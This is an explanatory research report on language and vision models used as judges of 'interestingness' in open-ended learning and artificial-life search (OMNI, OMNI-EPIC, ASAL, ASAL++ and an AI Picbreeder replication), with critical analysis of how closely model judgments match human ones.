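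OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each task the language model labels boring by 0.001 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose the agent is making equal progress on placing a table and on nine variations of collecting wood. With learning progress alone, the table gets 10% of the training. If the model labels the nine wood tasks boring, the table gets about 99%.

The first set of experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt begins with three worked examples that the researchers wrote. In one, the player can collect wood, and the answer is False for collecting one, two or three pieces of wood and True for everything else, including making three stone swords. The prompt then describes a player who wants to learn "as many different skills as possible", lists what the player does well, and asks for True or False on every other task. A later prompt, for GPT-4, also defines interesting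 tasks as those that are sufficiently different from what the agent can do, novel, diverse and worth learning. Its worked examples state that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. Human notions of interest therefore reached the system through both the model's training data and the researchers' instructions.

### Results in three simulated worlds

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where a player gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues defined 15 of its tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring ones, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that they stipulated the agent would always fail. BabyAI is a grid world of keys, balls, boxes and doors, with 1,364 tasks made of up to five instructions in a row. AI2-THOR is a near-photorealistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks there based on the agent's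 past successes and failures, without any worked examples, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
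| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (no fixed list) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI outperformed the other two methods in every environment. In Crafter it also learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because an agent that has learned to make one tool needs little extra practice to make a second. BabyAI was hard for all three methods, and the average success rate across its tasks stayed below 1%.

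The Crafter result is the clearest evidence that the labels helped, since the two better methods differ only in the labels. But the test is narrow, because the researchers planted the junk themselves and included examples of the same sort of junk in the prompt. The AI2-THOR result is harder to interpret because the learning-progress baseline there received randomly assembled tasks, most of which were too difficult. The gap between 2 and 13 therefore reflects GPT-4's ability to propose feasible tasks as well as interesting ones.

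### OMNI-EPIC: writing the worlds as well

A fixed world limits what an agent can ever find to do. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the first paper, let language models write the worlds in code (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code"). One cycle goes like this:

1. A language model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that the agent failed, and describes a new task meant to be both learnable and interesting.
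2. A language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets out the objects, how they move, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. If it doesn't run, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. If the answer is no, the system discards the task.
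4. An agent, usually a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions, trains on the task. It starts from the skills of whichever earlier agent mastered the most similar one.
5. A success-checking function, which the model also wrote, decides whether the agent has done the task. Mastered tasks join the archive. Failed ones go back for revision a limited number of times and then join the archive as failures.

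Faldor and colleagues compare the extra check in step 3 to a scientist who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. From three simple seed tasks, the system generated a construction site where the robot sorts debris while dodging a bulldozer, a restaurant where it clears tables, and a dodgeball arena. In one run, after the agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks. The agent learned 16 tasks in that run and failed 6. The interest check rejected only one, so most of the selection happened earlier, when the model proposed the tasks.

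To find out what the notion of interest contributed, the researchers removed it from the prompts and skipped the check. In a separate version, they removed the archive. They compared all three versions on two measures. To measure diversity, they converted each task's text and code into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They projected the embeddings onto a plane divided into cells and counted the cells that each run filled. The full system filled significantly more (p < 0.05). That claim of significance is fragile, because they ran each version only three times, and an exact version of their statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with three runs per version. These runs also trained no agents, and the researchers assumed that the robot could learn every task.

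The other measure, ANNECS-OMNI, counts the environments that a system creates and later solves, and that a foundation model judges interesting given the tasks already solved. Over five runs with real training, the full system scored significantly higher than the reduced versions, and its score kept rising for as long as the researchers had the resources to run it. Faldor and colleagues call this "a new high watermark" for the field. However, the full system used a language model's judgement of interest to choose its tasks, and the measure used another such judgement to score them. A reduced version whose tasks interested people but not the model would have scored lower than the full system.

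### Who observes what

| Question | OMNI | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent learn this task? | The agent's measured success rates | A language model's estimate, then training and a check in code |
| Is the task interesting? | GPT-3 or GPT-4 | A language model, when proposing the task and again before training |
| How well did the run go? | Number of tasks learned | Spread of embeddings, and tasks solved that a model judges interesting |
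| What do people do during the run? | Nothing | Nothing |

Before a run starts, people write the prompts, the seed tasks and, in Crafter, the list of what counts as boring, but they give no input after that.

Neither the learning row nor the interest row exactly matches a condition in the 2024 definition. In that definition, learnability concerns the observer's predictions, while in OMNI it concerns whether the agent gets better at a task. A person watching the robot might be able to predict every task after an hour while the robot is still learning to jump, or might have no idea what is coming next while the robot improves steadily.

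The interest judge is also a frozen model. Its weights don't change during the run, so its only information about the run is the text in its prompt. In Crafter the prompt can hold every task on the interesting list, but OMNI-EPIC's archive soon outgrows the prompt, so the model sees only the tasks most similar to the new one. Faldor and colleagues expect larger prompts to ease this limit, but add that partial ignorance may help creativity, as it sometimes does for human scientists.

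OMNI shows that a language model's labels can help an agent learn more tasks. But whether the run stays open-ended to a person depends on whether the model's labels agree with what people would find interesting.

### The argument from training data

Zhang and colleagues argue that foundation models have already learned human concepts of interest, because people often write about what excites and bores them and the models are trained to predict vast amounts of that writing. The argument is somewhat persuasive because it explains how one model can judge a game, a grid world and a kitchen without a new formula for each, and why it can take context into account. In a version of Crafter where the boring tasks included compounds such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", GPT-3's labels led to significantly better results than a simpler method that measured the distance between embeddings of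 the task descriptions. That method can mistakenly treat two familiar tasks joined by "and" as something new.

However, what people choose to write about is a skewed sample of what interests them, and a prompt may bring out only part of what a model has learned. Whether the model's judgments match people's is therefore an empirical question, and neither paper tests it by asking people.

Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with what they call an oracle. In Crafter, the oracle marks the 15 original tasks as interesting and the rest as boring, and in BabyAI it marks tasks with a single instruction as interesting. Agents trained with the language model's labels did about as well as agents trained with the oracle's, and most differences were not statistically significant. The researchers take this to suggest that the model captures key aspects of what people find interesting. But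 they designed the oracle by hand, without raters, and also wrote the examples in the prompts, so part of the match may come from their own judgments shaping both sets of labels.

Faldor and colleagues ran a study with 50 participants and found that their success detector agreed with people 72.7% of the time on whether the robot had completed a task. The study did not ask participants whether the tasks were worth attempting. The team also built a game in which people can steer the robot through the generated levels, which would be a natural way to collect those ratings.

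One experiment in Crafter shows that a judge of interest needs to suit the particular learner, even when that means departing from human judgment. The researchers added synonyms to the task list, so that "collect wood" and "gather wood" were separate entries with the same goal. GPT-3 labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already collect wood, as most people reading the list surely would have. But this agent received its tasks as codes for words, with no knowledge of English, and had to learn the meaning of "gather" from scratch. OMNI learned 307 tasks, compared with the oracle's 389. When the researchers added a note to the prompt that the agent had no prior grasp of language, OMNI learned 393.

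### Models and people rating the same items

Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, asked people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, the same questions about 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected five human answers to each question.

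Abdullahu and Grabner first asked whether each photograph was interesting, and nearly every answer was yes. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 92.9% of the images, but a judge who always answered yes would have done better. They therefore switched to comparisons, forming 2,500 random pairs and asking which of the two images was more interesting.

The researchers showed GPT-4o each pair of images in both orders. In 36% of pairs, it chose whichever image came second, so they compared its choices with human judgments only on the other 64% (1,599 pairs). On these, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority 66.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A judge who always picks the second image is right half the time, so counting the discarded pairs at 50% agreement lowers the figure to about 60%.

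The human raters did not agree much with each other either. At least four of the five chose the same image in 56.3% of pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected by chance. GPT-4o matched the majority choice in 73.8% of the pairs where at least four raters agreed and in 56.5% of the pairs where they split three to two.

GPT-4o matched people's choices better than the other predictors did, but not by much. On the pairs where people agreed, a model trained on which photographs Flickr users had marked as favourites matched them 69.6% of the time, and choosing the photograph with more comments matched them 68.0% of the time. GPT-4o agreed slightly more often with a model of visual beauty (75.1%) than with people. On a second dataset, drawn from film-like image sequences, accuracy fell to about 59%, both for a small model trained on GPT-4o's choices and for one trained on human choices.

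GPT-4o's choices also differed systematically from people's. It favoured vivid colours and action scenes that people passed over. It gave identical answers on all 116 pairs that remained after the order check, whether it was asked to answer as a man or a woman, as someone from Africa or North America, or as someone younger or older, although people's interests vary.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, ran a similar comparison of people and twelve language models on mathematics problems. They asked 63 people recruited online to rate competition-style problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. They measured agreement with $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of average ratings that the other set accounts for. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. By this measure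 the best models predicted average human interest about as well as other people did. However, the set had only 18 problems, and one of them was "What is 28 + 13?". Including such an easy problem tends to raise agreement.

The reasoning models, however, rated a problem as interesting almost exactly to the extent that they rated it difficult ($R^2$ of 0.9 or more), while the average for individual people was 0.47. Most models' ratings also had a much narrower or differently shaped distribution than the human group's. Mistral 7B, a small and comparatively weak model, came closest to the human distribution, and GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 were among the furthest from it. In this study at least, more capable models did not have more human tastes, so the stronger models of 2026 may not have closed the gap.

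### When the items are unlike the training data

An open-ended system is supposed to move beyond what is familiar, so the most relevant evidence is how well a model's interest ratings match people's on items that people did not write. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 competition problems, discarded the invalid ones, and asked a new group of 30 people to rate a selection without saying where the problems came from. People found them reasonably interesting, with averages of about 59 to 63 out of 100, but the models were poor at predicting which ones people would like. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and people's was 0.336 ($R^2$ of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. How well a model matched people on human-written problems also did not significantly predict how well it matched them on model-written ones.

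This resembles OMNI-EPIC, where language models both write and judge the tasks. The sample was small, and people may have disagreed with each other more about these problems, which would lower any correlation. Still, agreement weakened on the model-written problems, whose embeddings fell in a different region from those of the human-written ones.

A weak correlation between human and model ratings matters more when a system keeps only the items the model rates highest. Suppose, for illustration, that the two ratings are related linearly and that the system picks items scoring three standard deviations above the model's average. With a correlation of 0.88 (an $R^2$ of 0.78, the best result on human-written problems), people would on average rate those items about 2.6 standard deviations above their own average. With a correlation of 0.336, they would rate them only about 1.0 above. The more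 items the system generates and discards to find a high score, the more of that score is likely to be the model's error. OMNI selects only mildly for high ratings, because it asks its judge for a yes or no and never trains the generator to get a yes. Zhang and colleagues expect the judge to become a poor guide if a generator is trained that way.

The agreement on familiar items supports the claim that a model can recognise the repeats and near-copies that almost everyone would find dull, which is what OMNI used it for. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would judge a task that resembles nothing in its training data. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of their system's environments, but they concede that they cannot rule out that it reproduces environments like those in its training data. They conjecture that the judge could generalise well beyond human data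 as the archive grows, and leave this for future research.

When people and a model disagree about an unfamiliar item, the model isn't necessarily wrong. In one of Abdullahu and Grabner's pairs, all five people preferred a photograph of a bird, while GPT-4o chose one of what looked like an insect all five times. The insect was an intricate metal sculpture, and the researchers suspect that people glanced at it and didn't notice. Those people might have changed their minds after a closer look, or they might just like birds, and we can't tell which from five choices.

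Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the language model's judgements in line with people's by having people rate its output from time to time and retraining it on their ratings, a method they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. This would require the human labour that OMNI was designed to avoid, and neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC implements the method.

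## A frozen vision model as observer: the search for artificial life with ASAL

OMNI asks a language model a question and acts on the answer. Researchers can also use a model as an observer through its embeddings alone. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), which runs a simulation, passes frames of it to a vision model, and measures how far each frame's embedding is from those of all earlier frames. Kenneth Stanley worked on both OMNI and ASAL.

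### Simple rules, moving patterns

The best-known artificial-life simulation is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. These rules produce patterns that travel across the grid, called spaceships, and people have built working computers inside the game.

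A cell is alive or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbours, so a rule of this type sets the cell's next state in 18 cases. That makes $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible rules. Kumar and colleagues call a family of simulations like this a *substrate*, and they also used four others. Lenia is a version of the Game of Life with continuous space and time, and its patterns often look like cells under a microscope. Boids are simulated birds that steer in response to their neighbours. In Particle Life, coloured particles attract or repel each other depending on their colours. Neural cellular automata replace the rule table with a small neural network.

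Researchers usually can't tell from a simulation's rules what it will do, so they have designed artificial life simulations by hunch and by trial and error. A computer could search through possible simulations much faster, but it needs a number that measures how good each one is, and earlier formulas for life or complexity did not capture what people meant by those words.

ASAL computes its number with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings. Like OMNI's judge, CLIP is frozen. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

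### Three kinds of search

**Target search** looks for a simulation whose picture matches a text prompt, such as "a caterpillar". An optimiser varies the parameters and keeps those whose final frame is most similar to the prompt. With a sequence of prompts, the simulation must match each one in turn at successive moments. When Kumar and colleagues used "one cell" followed by "two cells", the search found an update rule that makes a cell divide.

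**Open-endedness search** uses no prompt. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise this score:

$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T'<T}\left\langle \mathrm{VLM}_{img}(\mathrm{RS}^T(\theta)),\ \mathrm{VLM}_{img}(\mathrm{RS}^{T'}(\theta))\right\rangle\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{RS}^T(\theta)$ is the picture after $T$ steps, $\mathrm{VLM}_{img}$ turns it into an embedding, and the angle brackets give the similarity of two embeddings. The score is the average, over the run, of each picture's similarity to the most similar earlier picture. A low score means the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike its earlier ones.

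**Illumination** applies the same idea across simulations instead of across time. It builds a large collection of simulations and repeatedly discards those that most resemble their nearest neighbours. In Lenia and Boids, Kumar and colleagues kept a collection of 8,192 simulations and ran 100,000 rounds, adding 32 mutated simulations and removing 32 in each round.

The following four frames, with invented similarities, show how the open-endedness score works:

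| Frame | Similarity to frame 1 | Similarity to frame 2 | Similarity to frame 3 | Highest | One minus highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The score is the average of the "highest" column, about 0.82. Frame 4 looks quite different from frame 3, but it almost repeats frame 1, so it adds very little novelty. If frame 4's highest similarity to any earlier frame had been 0.60, the score would have been 0.70. A simulation that alternates between two images therefore scores badly, even if each frame differs sharply from the one before.

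### What the searches found

Kumar and colleagues searched for open-endedness only among the 262,144 Life-like rules, which are few enough to test one by one. They ran each rule from 256 random starting grids for 2,048 steps and scored 32 frames per run. They left out Lenia and Boids because early trials suggested that neither could sustain novelty for long, and neural cellular automata because they suspected these could produce almost any image without meaningful structure.

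The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of the rules. That is encouraging, since people had singled it out as interesting decades before CLIP existed, but 5% of the rules is still about 13,000. The best-scoring rules, which produced patterns that neither froze nor filled the grid with chaos, lay close together when the researchers plotted all the rules by their embeddings. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, announced that ASAL had found rules "more open-ended and expressive than the original Conway's Game of Life". That is correct by CLIP's measure, but the score doesn't establish whether people would find as much in those rules as enthusiasts have found in the Game of Life over many years.

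The other searches also found patterns that the researchers had not seen before, including cell-like forms in Lenia and flocks of Boids that snake or circle. Some of the measurements look useful too. In Particle Life, caterpillars appeared only with at least 1,000 particles. In one Lenia run, the CLIP embedding stopped changing when the picture seemed to go still, so a program could use it to decide when to stop a run.

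Kumar and colleagues describe these measurements as "human-aligned" and say that the open-endedness search finds worlds that stay interesting to a human observer. They do not report asking any human raters. They argue that novelty for the model should also be novelty for a person, because earlier research found similarities between the representations of large vision models and those of people. To support this, they replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and with raw pixels. Judging by eye, they found that both models gave a more human-like variety of patterns than pixels did, and that CLIP did slightly better than DINOv2. They also plotted three simulations in CLIP's embedding space. The one that ASAL had chosen moved further than the Game of Life, which was largely to be expected because ASAL had chosen it for its movement in that space.

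*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for AI-generated art with people's ratings of how well each picture followed its prompt. The correlation was around 0.4 for every version of CLIP, which gives a rough idea of how well CLIP's similarities track human judgment, at least for matching images to prompts. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) later applied embedding-based measures of novelty to pictures people had made, which comes closer to a test against human taste.

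One independent study has checked ASAL's open-endedness scores against a measure not based on CLIP. In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) ran all 262,144 Life-like rules and found that 20,152 of them (7.69%) had patterns that appeared in more and more copies over time. The rank correlation between having such patterns and ASAL's score was −0.002, effectively zero. Yin concludes that self-replication is independent of the kind of visual variety that embeddings capture, and notes that many self-replicating rules look repetitive.

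This doesn't refute the score, because a world could be open-ended without containing anything that copies itself. A rank correlation would also miss some relationships, such as replicators clustering at middling scores. Still, self-replication is one of the things artificial-life researchers most want to find, and a high ASAL score apparently doesn't help them find it.

### Testing the score against the definition

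Kumar and colleagues write that their formulation "outsources the subjectivity of measuring open-endedness" to the choice of embedding, which serves as the observer. The 2024 definition needs more than an embedding as its observer, because it requires a sequence to be learnable as well as novel. The derivations below are this report's own.

Let $z_T$ be the embedding of frame $T$, scaled to length 1. The natural way to turn ASAL's score into a loss is to suppose that the observer predicts each later frame by pointing to the most similar frame so far:

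$$\ell(t,T)=1-\max_{s\le t}\,\langle z_s,z_T\rangle$$

If $t=T-1$, the maximum covers all frames before $T$, as in the formula by Kumar and colleagues. The average of $\ell(T-1,T)$ over the sampled frames is therefore one minus their score.

**Learnability.** An observer who has seen more frames has more candidates to choose from, and adding candidates can never lower a maximum. So for any $t<t'<T$,

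$$\ell(t',T)\le\ell(t,T)$$

This is true of every sequence of pictures whatsoever. A version of learnability that only forbade the loss from rising would therefore exclude nothing.

The actual condition requires the loss to fall with each extra frame, which this loss does not guarantee. In the four-frame example, the loss on frame 4 is 0.05 after one frame and stays there after two and three, because frame 1 remains the best match. But static can meet the strict condition if each frame is an independent random draw and no two frames have exactly the same embedding. After $t+1$ frames, each of them is equally likely to be the closest match to a later one, so the newest frame is the closest with probability $1/(t+1)$. The loss falls when it is and stays the same otherwise. The average loss therefore falls with every frame, although the observer has learned only what more static looks like.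 The tolerant version of learnability excludes static here, as it did for the noisy TV, because after nine frames there is a 90% chance that a tenth will not help at all.

Hughes and colleagues write that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. ASAL's observer compares each new frame with a growing list of earlier ones, but CLIP itself never changes. A person who watches a spaceship cross the grid soon learns to predict where it will be next, while ASAL's observer can only measure how similar a frame is to its closest earlier match.

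Under this loss, static still fails the definition's novelty condition, as the noisy TV did. ASAL's score leaves out that condition and averages how far each frame is from the nearest earlier one, so static scores well whenever the embedding places different frames of static far apart, as raw pixels do. If half the cells on a 64 by 64 grid are alive at random, two such frames have a pixel similarity of about 0.5, so every frame would count as highly novel. CLIP probably gives all static nearly the same embedding, much as one screen of static looks like another to people. If so, static scores poorly only because of how CLIP was trained.

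**Novelty has to run out.** Embeddings of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere, and the sphere has limited room. Say that a frame counts as new only if its similarity to every earlier frame is at most $1-\varepsilon$. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is two minus twice their similarity, so any two new frames are at least $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ apart. If the sphere were just a circle and $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, there would be room for six new frames, one every 60 degrees. In $d$ dimensions, balls of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/2$ around the new frames can't overlap, and they all fit inside one slightly larger ball. Comparing volumes gives a limit on the number $N$ of new frames:

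$$N\le\left(1+\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, only finitely many frames can have novelty above $\varepsilon$. The novelty of each new frame therefore tends to zero as a run goes on, and so does the average over the whole run. Any simulation would approach the worst possible score if it ran long enough.

The limit has no practical effect on a run of 32 frames. With 512 dimensions, a typical size for CLIP, and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it exceeds $10^{440}$. The simulations are also finite. A 64 by 64 grid has $2^{4096}$ possible states, and since the next state depends only on the current one, any Life-like rule must eventually repeat a state. The limit does matter for Sakana AI's claim, in describing the method, that the search can look for simulations that keep generating novelty forever, because no score of this form could identify one.

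The definition by Hughes and colleagues gives an odd result when the embedding is bounded. A picture could fade towards another ever more slowly, so that the embeddings of successive frames lie 0, 45, 60 and 67.5 degrees from the first frame, and so on towards 90. However many frames the observer has seen, each later frame is further from them than the one before it, so the sequence is novel. Each extra frame also brings the observer closer to any given later frame, so the sequence is learnable. This endless fade therefore strictly meets the definition of open-endedness. ASAL's measure gives a more sensible result: the novelty of the second, third and fourth frames is 0.29, 0.03 and 0.01, and it keeps falling. The two differ because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, novelty in their sense has "no necessary relationship to distances in the space of artifacts".

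### Differences that CLIP doesn't register

In a short run, the information the embedding leaves out is the more serious limit. ASAL counts no novelty between two frames with the same embedding, however different they look to a person. Because the model is frozen, it can't learn to notice a distinction it missed at first, as a person could.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP treats as nearly identical (similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2 places far apart (below 0.6). From these pairs it built 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. The differences CLIP missed fell into nine types, including orientation, number, position and viewpoint. Larger models and more training data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. The questions deliberately targeted CLIP's weaknesses,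 so they don't show how often it fails on ordinary images. But number changes when a pattern copies itself and position changes when it travels, so CLIP's weakness on both may partly explain why Yin found no link between ASAL's scores and self-replication.

Developers can reduce these failures by retraining. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to capture more visual detail and improved its results on the same nine types. However, *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that even recent versions of CLIP have a systematic bias towards the centre of the image, which would matter for a simulation whose most interesting events happen near an edge. *Same Space or Not* (2026) used a test similar to ASAL's measure. Each question offered four views of a scene, one of which contradicted the others, and CLIP's answer was the view whose embedding was least similar to the rest. Across 1,000 questions, nine versions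 of CLIP scored between 19.0% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The task is harder than ASAL's because the right answer depends on ignoring the change of viewpoint, but the results show that the item furthest away in the embedding is often not the one a person would call different.

ASAL also gives CLIP still images, one for every 64 steps of a Life-like run, so CLIP gets no direct information about movement. Kumar and colleagues suggest using video models instead. These could help with movement, but any frozen video model would have gaps of its own.

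### ASAL++: a second model proposes the targets

In ASAL's target search, a person has to choose the prompts before the search begins. They can't take advantage of something interesting that turns up along the way. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, gave this job to a second model. Their method, ASAL++, works in a loop:

1. A person writes a starting prompt, and ASAL searches for a Lenia simulation that matches it.
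2. Gemma-3, a small open model from Google that accepts video and text, receives a video of the result and proposes the next target. In one variant, the instructions tell it to choose something significantly different from the past that leads to "interesting lifelike behaviour".
3. ASAL searches again for the new target, starting from the parameters it has just found, and the loop repeats.

In the first version, Evolved Supervised Targets (EST), the simulation only has to match the latest prompt, and Gemma-3 receives only the latest prompt and video. In the second, Evolved Temporal Targets (ETT), the simulation has to pass through every prompt so far in order, and Gemma-3 receives the whole list. Baid and colleagues ran both from nine starting prompts, including "a microbe", "a caterpillar" and "a pepperoni pizza". Each run had eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps.

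They scored the results with one minus the highest similarity to an earlier frame, so here a higher number means more novelty.

| Version | Average novelty score | Average change from first to last simulation |
|---|---|---|
| EST | 0.052 | +0.009 ± 0.004 |
| ETT | 0.049 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |

Baid and colleagues take the EST result as evidence that ASAL++ increases diversity over plain ASAL, which corresponds to the first simulation in each run, but the evidence is thin. The score rose in seven of the nine runs and fell in two, and a t-test on the nine published differences gives a p-value just above 0.05. There was no clear change for ETT. The scores are also low in absolute terms, since a score of 0.05 means that the closest earlier frame had a similarity of 0.95, the minimum *Eyes Wide Shut?* used when looking for pairs that CLIP confuses.

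A bigger problem is that these scores measure novelty within a single simulation, while ASAL++ is meant to produce a series of simulations that keeps changing. To judge the series, the paper relies on the researchers' own descriptions. They saw EST jump between quite different forms, with little trace of earlier rounds in later ones. ETT gave more coherent sequences, such as a microbe that became clusters of microbes and then began to move. Baid and colleagues report no ratings by anyone outside the team.

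The loop also got stuck. Starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds, although the ETT instructions contained all previous prompts and a request for something new. In some runs the pattern disappeared from the screen permanently. From "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 moved straight to "pulsating bioluminescence", and the researchers suspect that its training data links pictures of Lenia with biology. They expect larger models to have less of this bias.

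ASAL++ removes one of ASAL's limits, because after the first prompt nobody has to decide in advance what the search is for. Gemma-3's weights are as frozen as CLIP's, but the video and the list of prompts give it some information about the history of the run. The other limits remain. CLIP still determines whether a simulation matches its target, so if two targets differ only in a way that CLIP doesn't register, nothing pushes the search to produce two different simulations. The novelty score still has a ceiling, and nothing in the loop measures whether any person or model gets better at predicting what comes next. Gemma-3 also has biases of its own, so the search can now stop producing new things because Gemma-3 stops proposing new targets, even when Lenia could still produce new simulations and CLIP could still tell them apart.

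## Vision-language models in place of people on Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from August 2007 until about 2016, left a record of people searching by hand. No such record exists for OMNI's or ASAL's search, so their results can't be compared with human ones. The site displayed 15 pictures, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site produced 15 offspring with small random changes. Visitors repeated this until they had something worth publishing. Anyone could then continue breeding from the published picture, which the site called branching. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted more than 7,500 published images by August 2010, 88% of which had started as a branch of another. A session lasted about 20 generations on average, but because sessions built on each other, the average image had about 151 generations of breeding behind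 it.

Each picture is drawn by a small neural network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network). The network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns a hue, saturation and brightness. Breeding changes the connections in the network and sometimes adds a node, so pictures can become more complex over time. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the vast majority of images these networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs. Picbreeder's users still found thousands of interesting ones, including faces, skulls, butterflies and cars.

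Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, describes how he found a car. He had branched from an alien face because he wanted more alien faces, and over the generations the eyes sank and turned into wheels. Had he been looking for a car he would never have picked the face, and he only had the face because somebody else had bred it. Woolley and Stanley tested a related claim by giving Picbreeder's algorithm a published image, such as the Skull or the Butterfly, as a fixed target. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports, the algorithm could not find the images again. (Other methods can. Gradient descent on a network of fixed shape reproduces them well.)

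### Replacing the visitors

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Sam Earle, Kai Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and put vision-language models in the visitors' place. In the terms of the 2024 definition, the visitors were proxy observers, because their choices steered what the site produced next. The replication swaps those observers and tries to keep the rest of the system the same. A session goes like this:

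1. A fresh instance of the model, which the paper calls an agent, receives 100 images from the shared archive. They come in five sets of 20: the top-rated, the best recent ones, the most branched, the latest, and a random selection. The agent branches from one of them or starts from random pictures.
2. In each generation it receives 15 candidates, picks one or more parents and gives a sentence or two of reasons. It can also adjust the strength of mutation and switch between colour and greyscale.
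3. After 20 generations it must publish one picture and give it a title.
4. After every fifth publication, once the archive holds 100 images, a separate instance with no knowledge of earlier sessions rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5.

Ten agents worked in parallel on each archive. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by default and ran every setting six times, for 2,000 sessions each. For comparison, they used 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, along with each image's ancestry.

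The agents' sessions differ from the original human ones in length and in the options available. At first the agents could publish at any time, but they published near-copies in quick succession, so the researchers fixed each session at 20 generations. Human sessions lasted a median of 11 generations, and the longest ran to 765. People could also step back a generation, ask for a new set of candidates, or quit without publishing, but the agents' instructions don't include these options.

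The prompt gives the agents a goal, to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", whereas Picbreeder gave its visitors none. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, says that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. It is right that they had no target image, but the prompt gives them a fairly good idea of what counts as a good picture.

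### How the researchers scored an archive

*Semantic recall* measures how close an archive comes to depicting 1,824 everyday nouns. SigLIP 2, which like CLIP places images and text in one embedding space, embeds every noun and picture, and only the picture closest to each noun counts. Earle and colleagues define the score as a distance, but they treat higher values as better, and the human archive scores above the random one. The published figures therefore make sense only as similarities, averaged over the nouns.

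*Visual coverage* measures how widely the pictures spread out in the embedding space of a SigLIP 2 variant that other researchers had adjusted to bring it closer to human perception. A program selects 100 representative pictures, each time adding the one furthest from those already selected, then finds the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 cover the whole archive. *Semantic coverage* is the same calculation on captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each picture in one sentence, and another model embeds the sentences.

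*Tree balance* measures how evenly descendants are spread across the branches of the archive's family tree. It is low when a few lines have most of the descendants. It is the only one of the four that can be calculated without a model.

Repetition does not lower either kind of coverage. An archive could contain 1,899 copies of one fox, which make up 95% of it, and 101 other pictures that are unlike the fox and unlike each other. The program can put spheres around only 100 of these 102 different pictures, so the other two lie far from any centre and the radius is large.

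The table shows average scores. In the default setting, an agent can see one previous turn, makes all its own selections, and has no personality prompt. Each of the other agent rows changes one of these settings. Standard errors are about 0.001 for recall and mostly about 0.01 or less for coverage.

| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
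| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% random selections | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random selections | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
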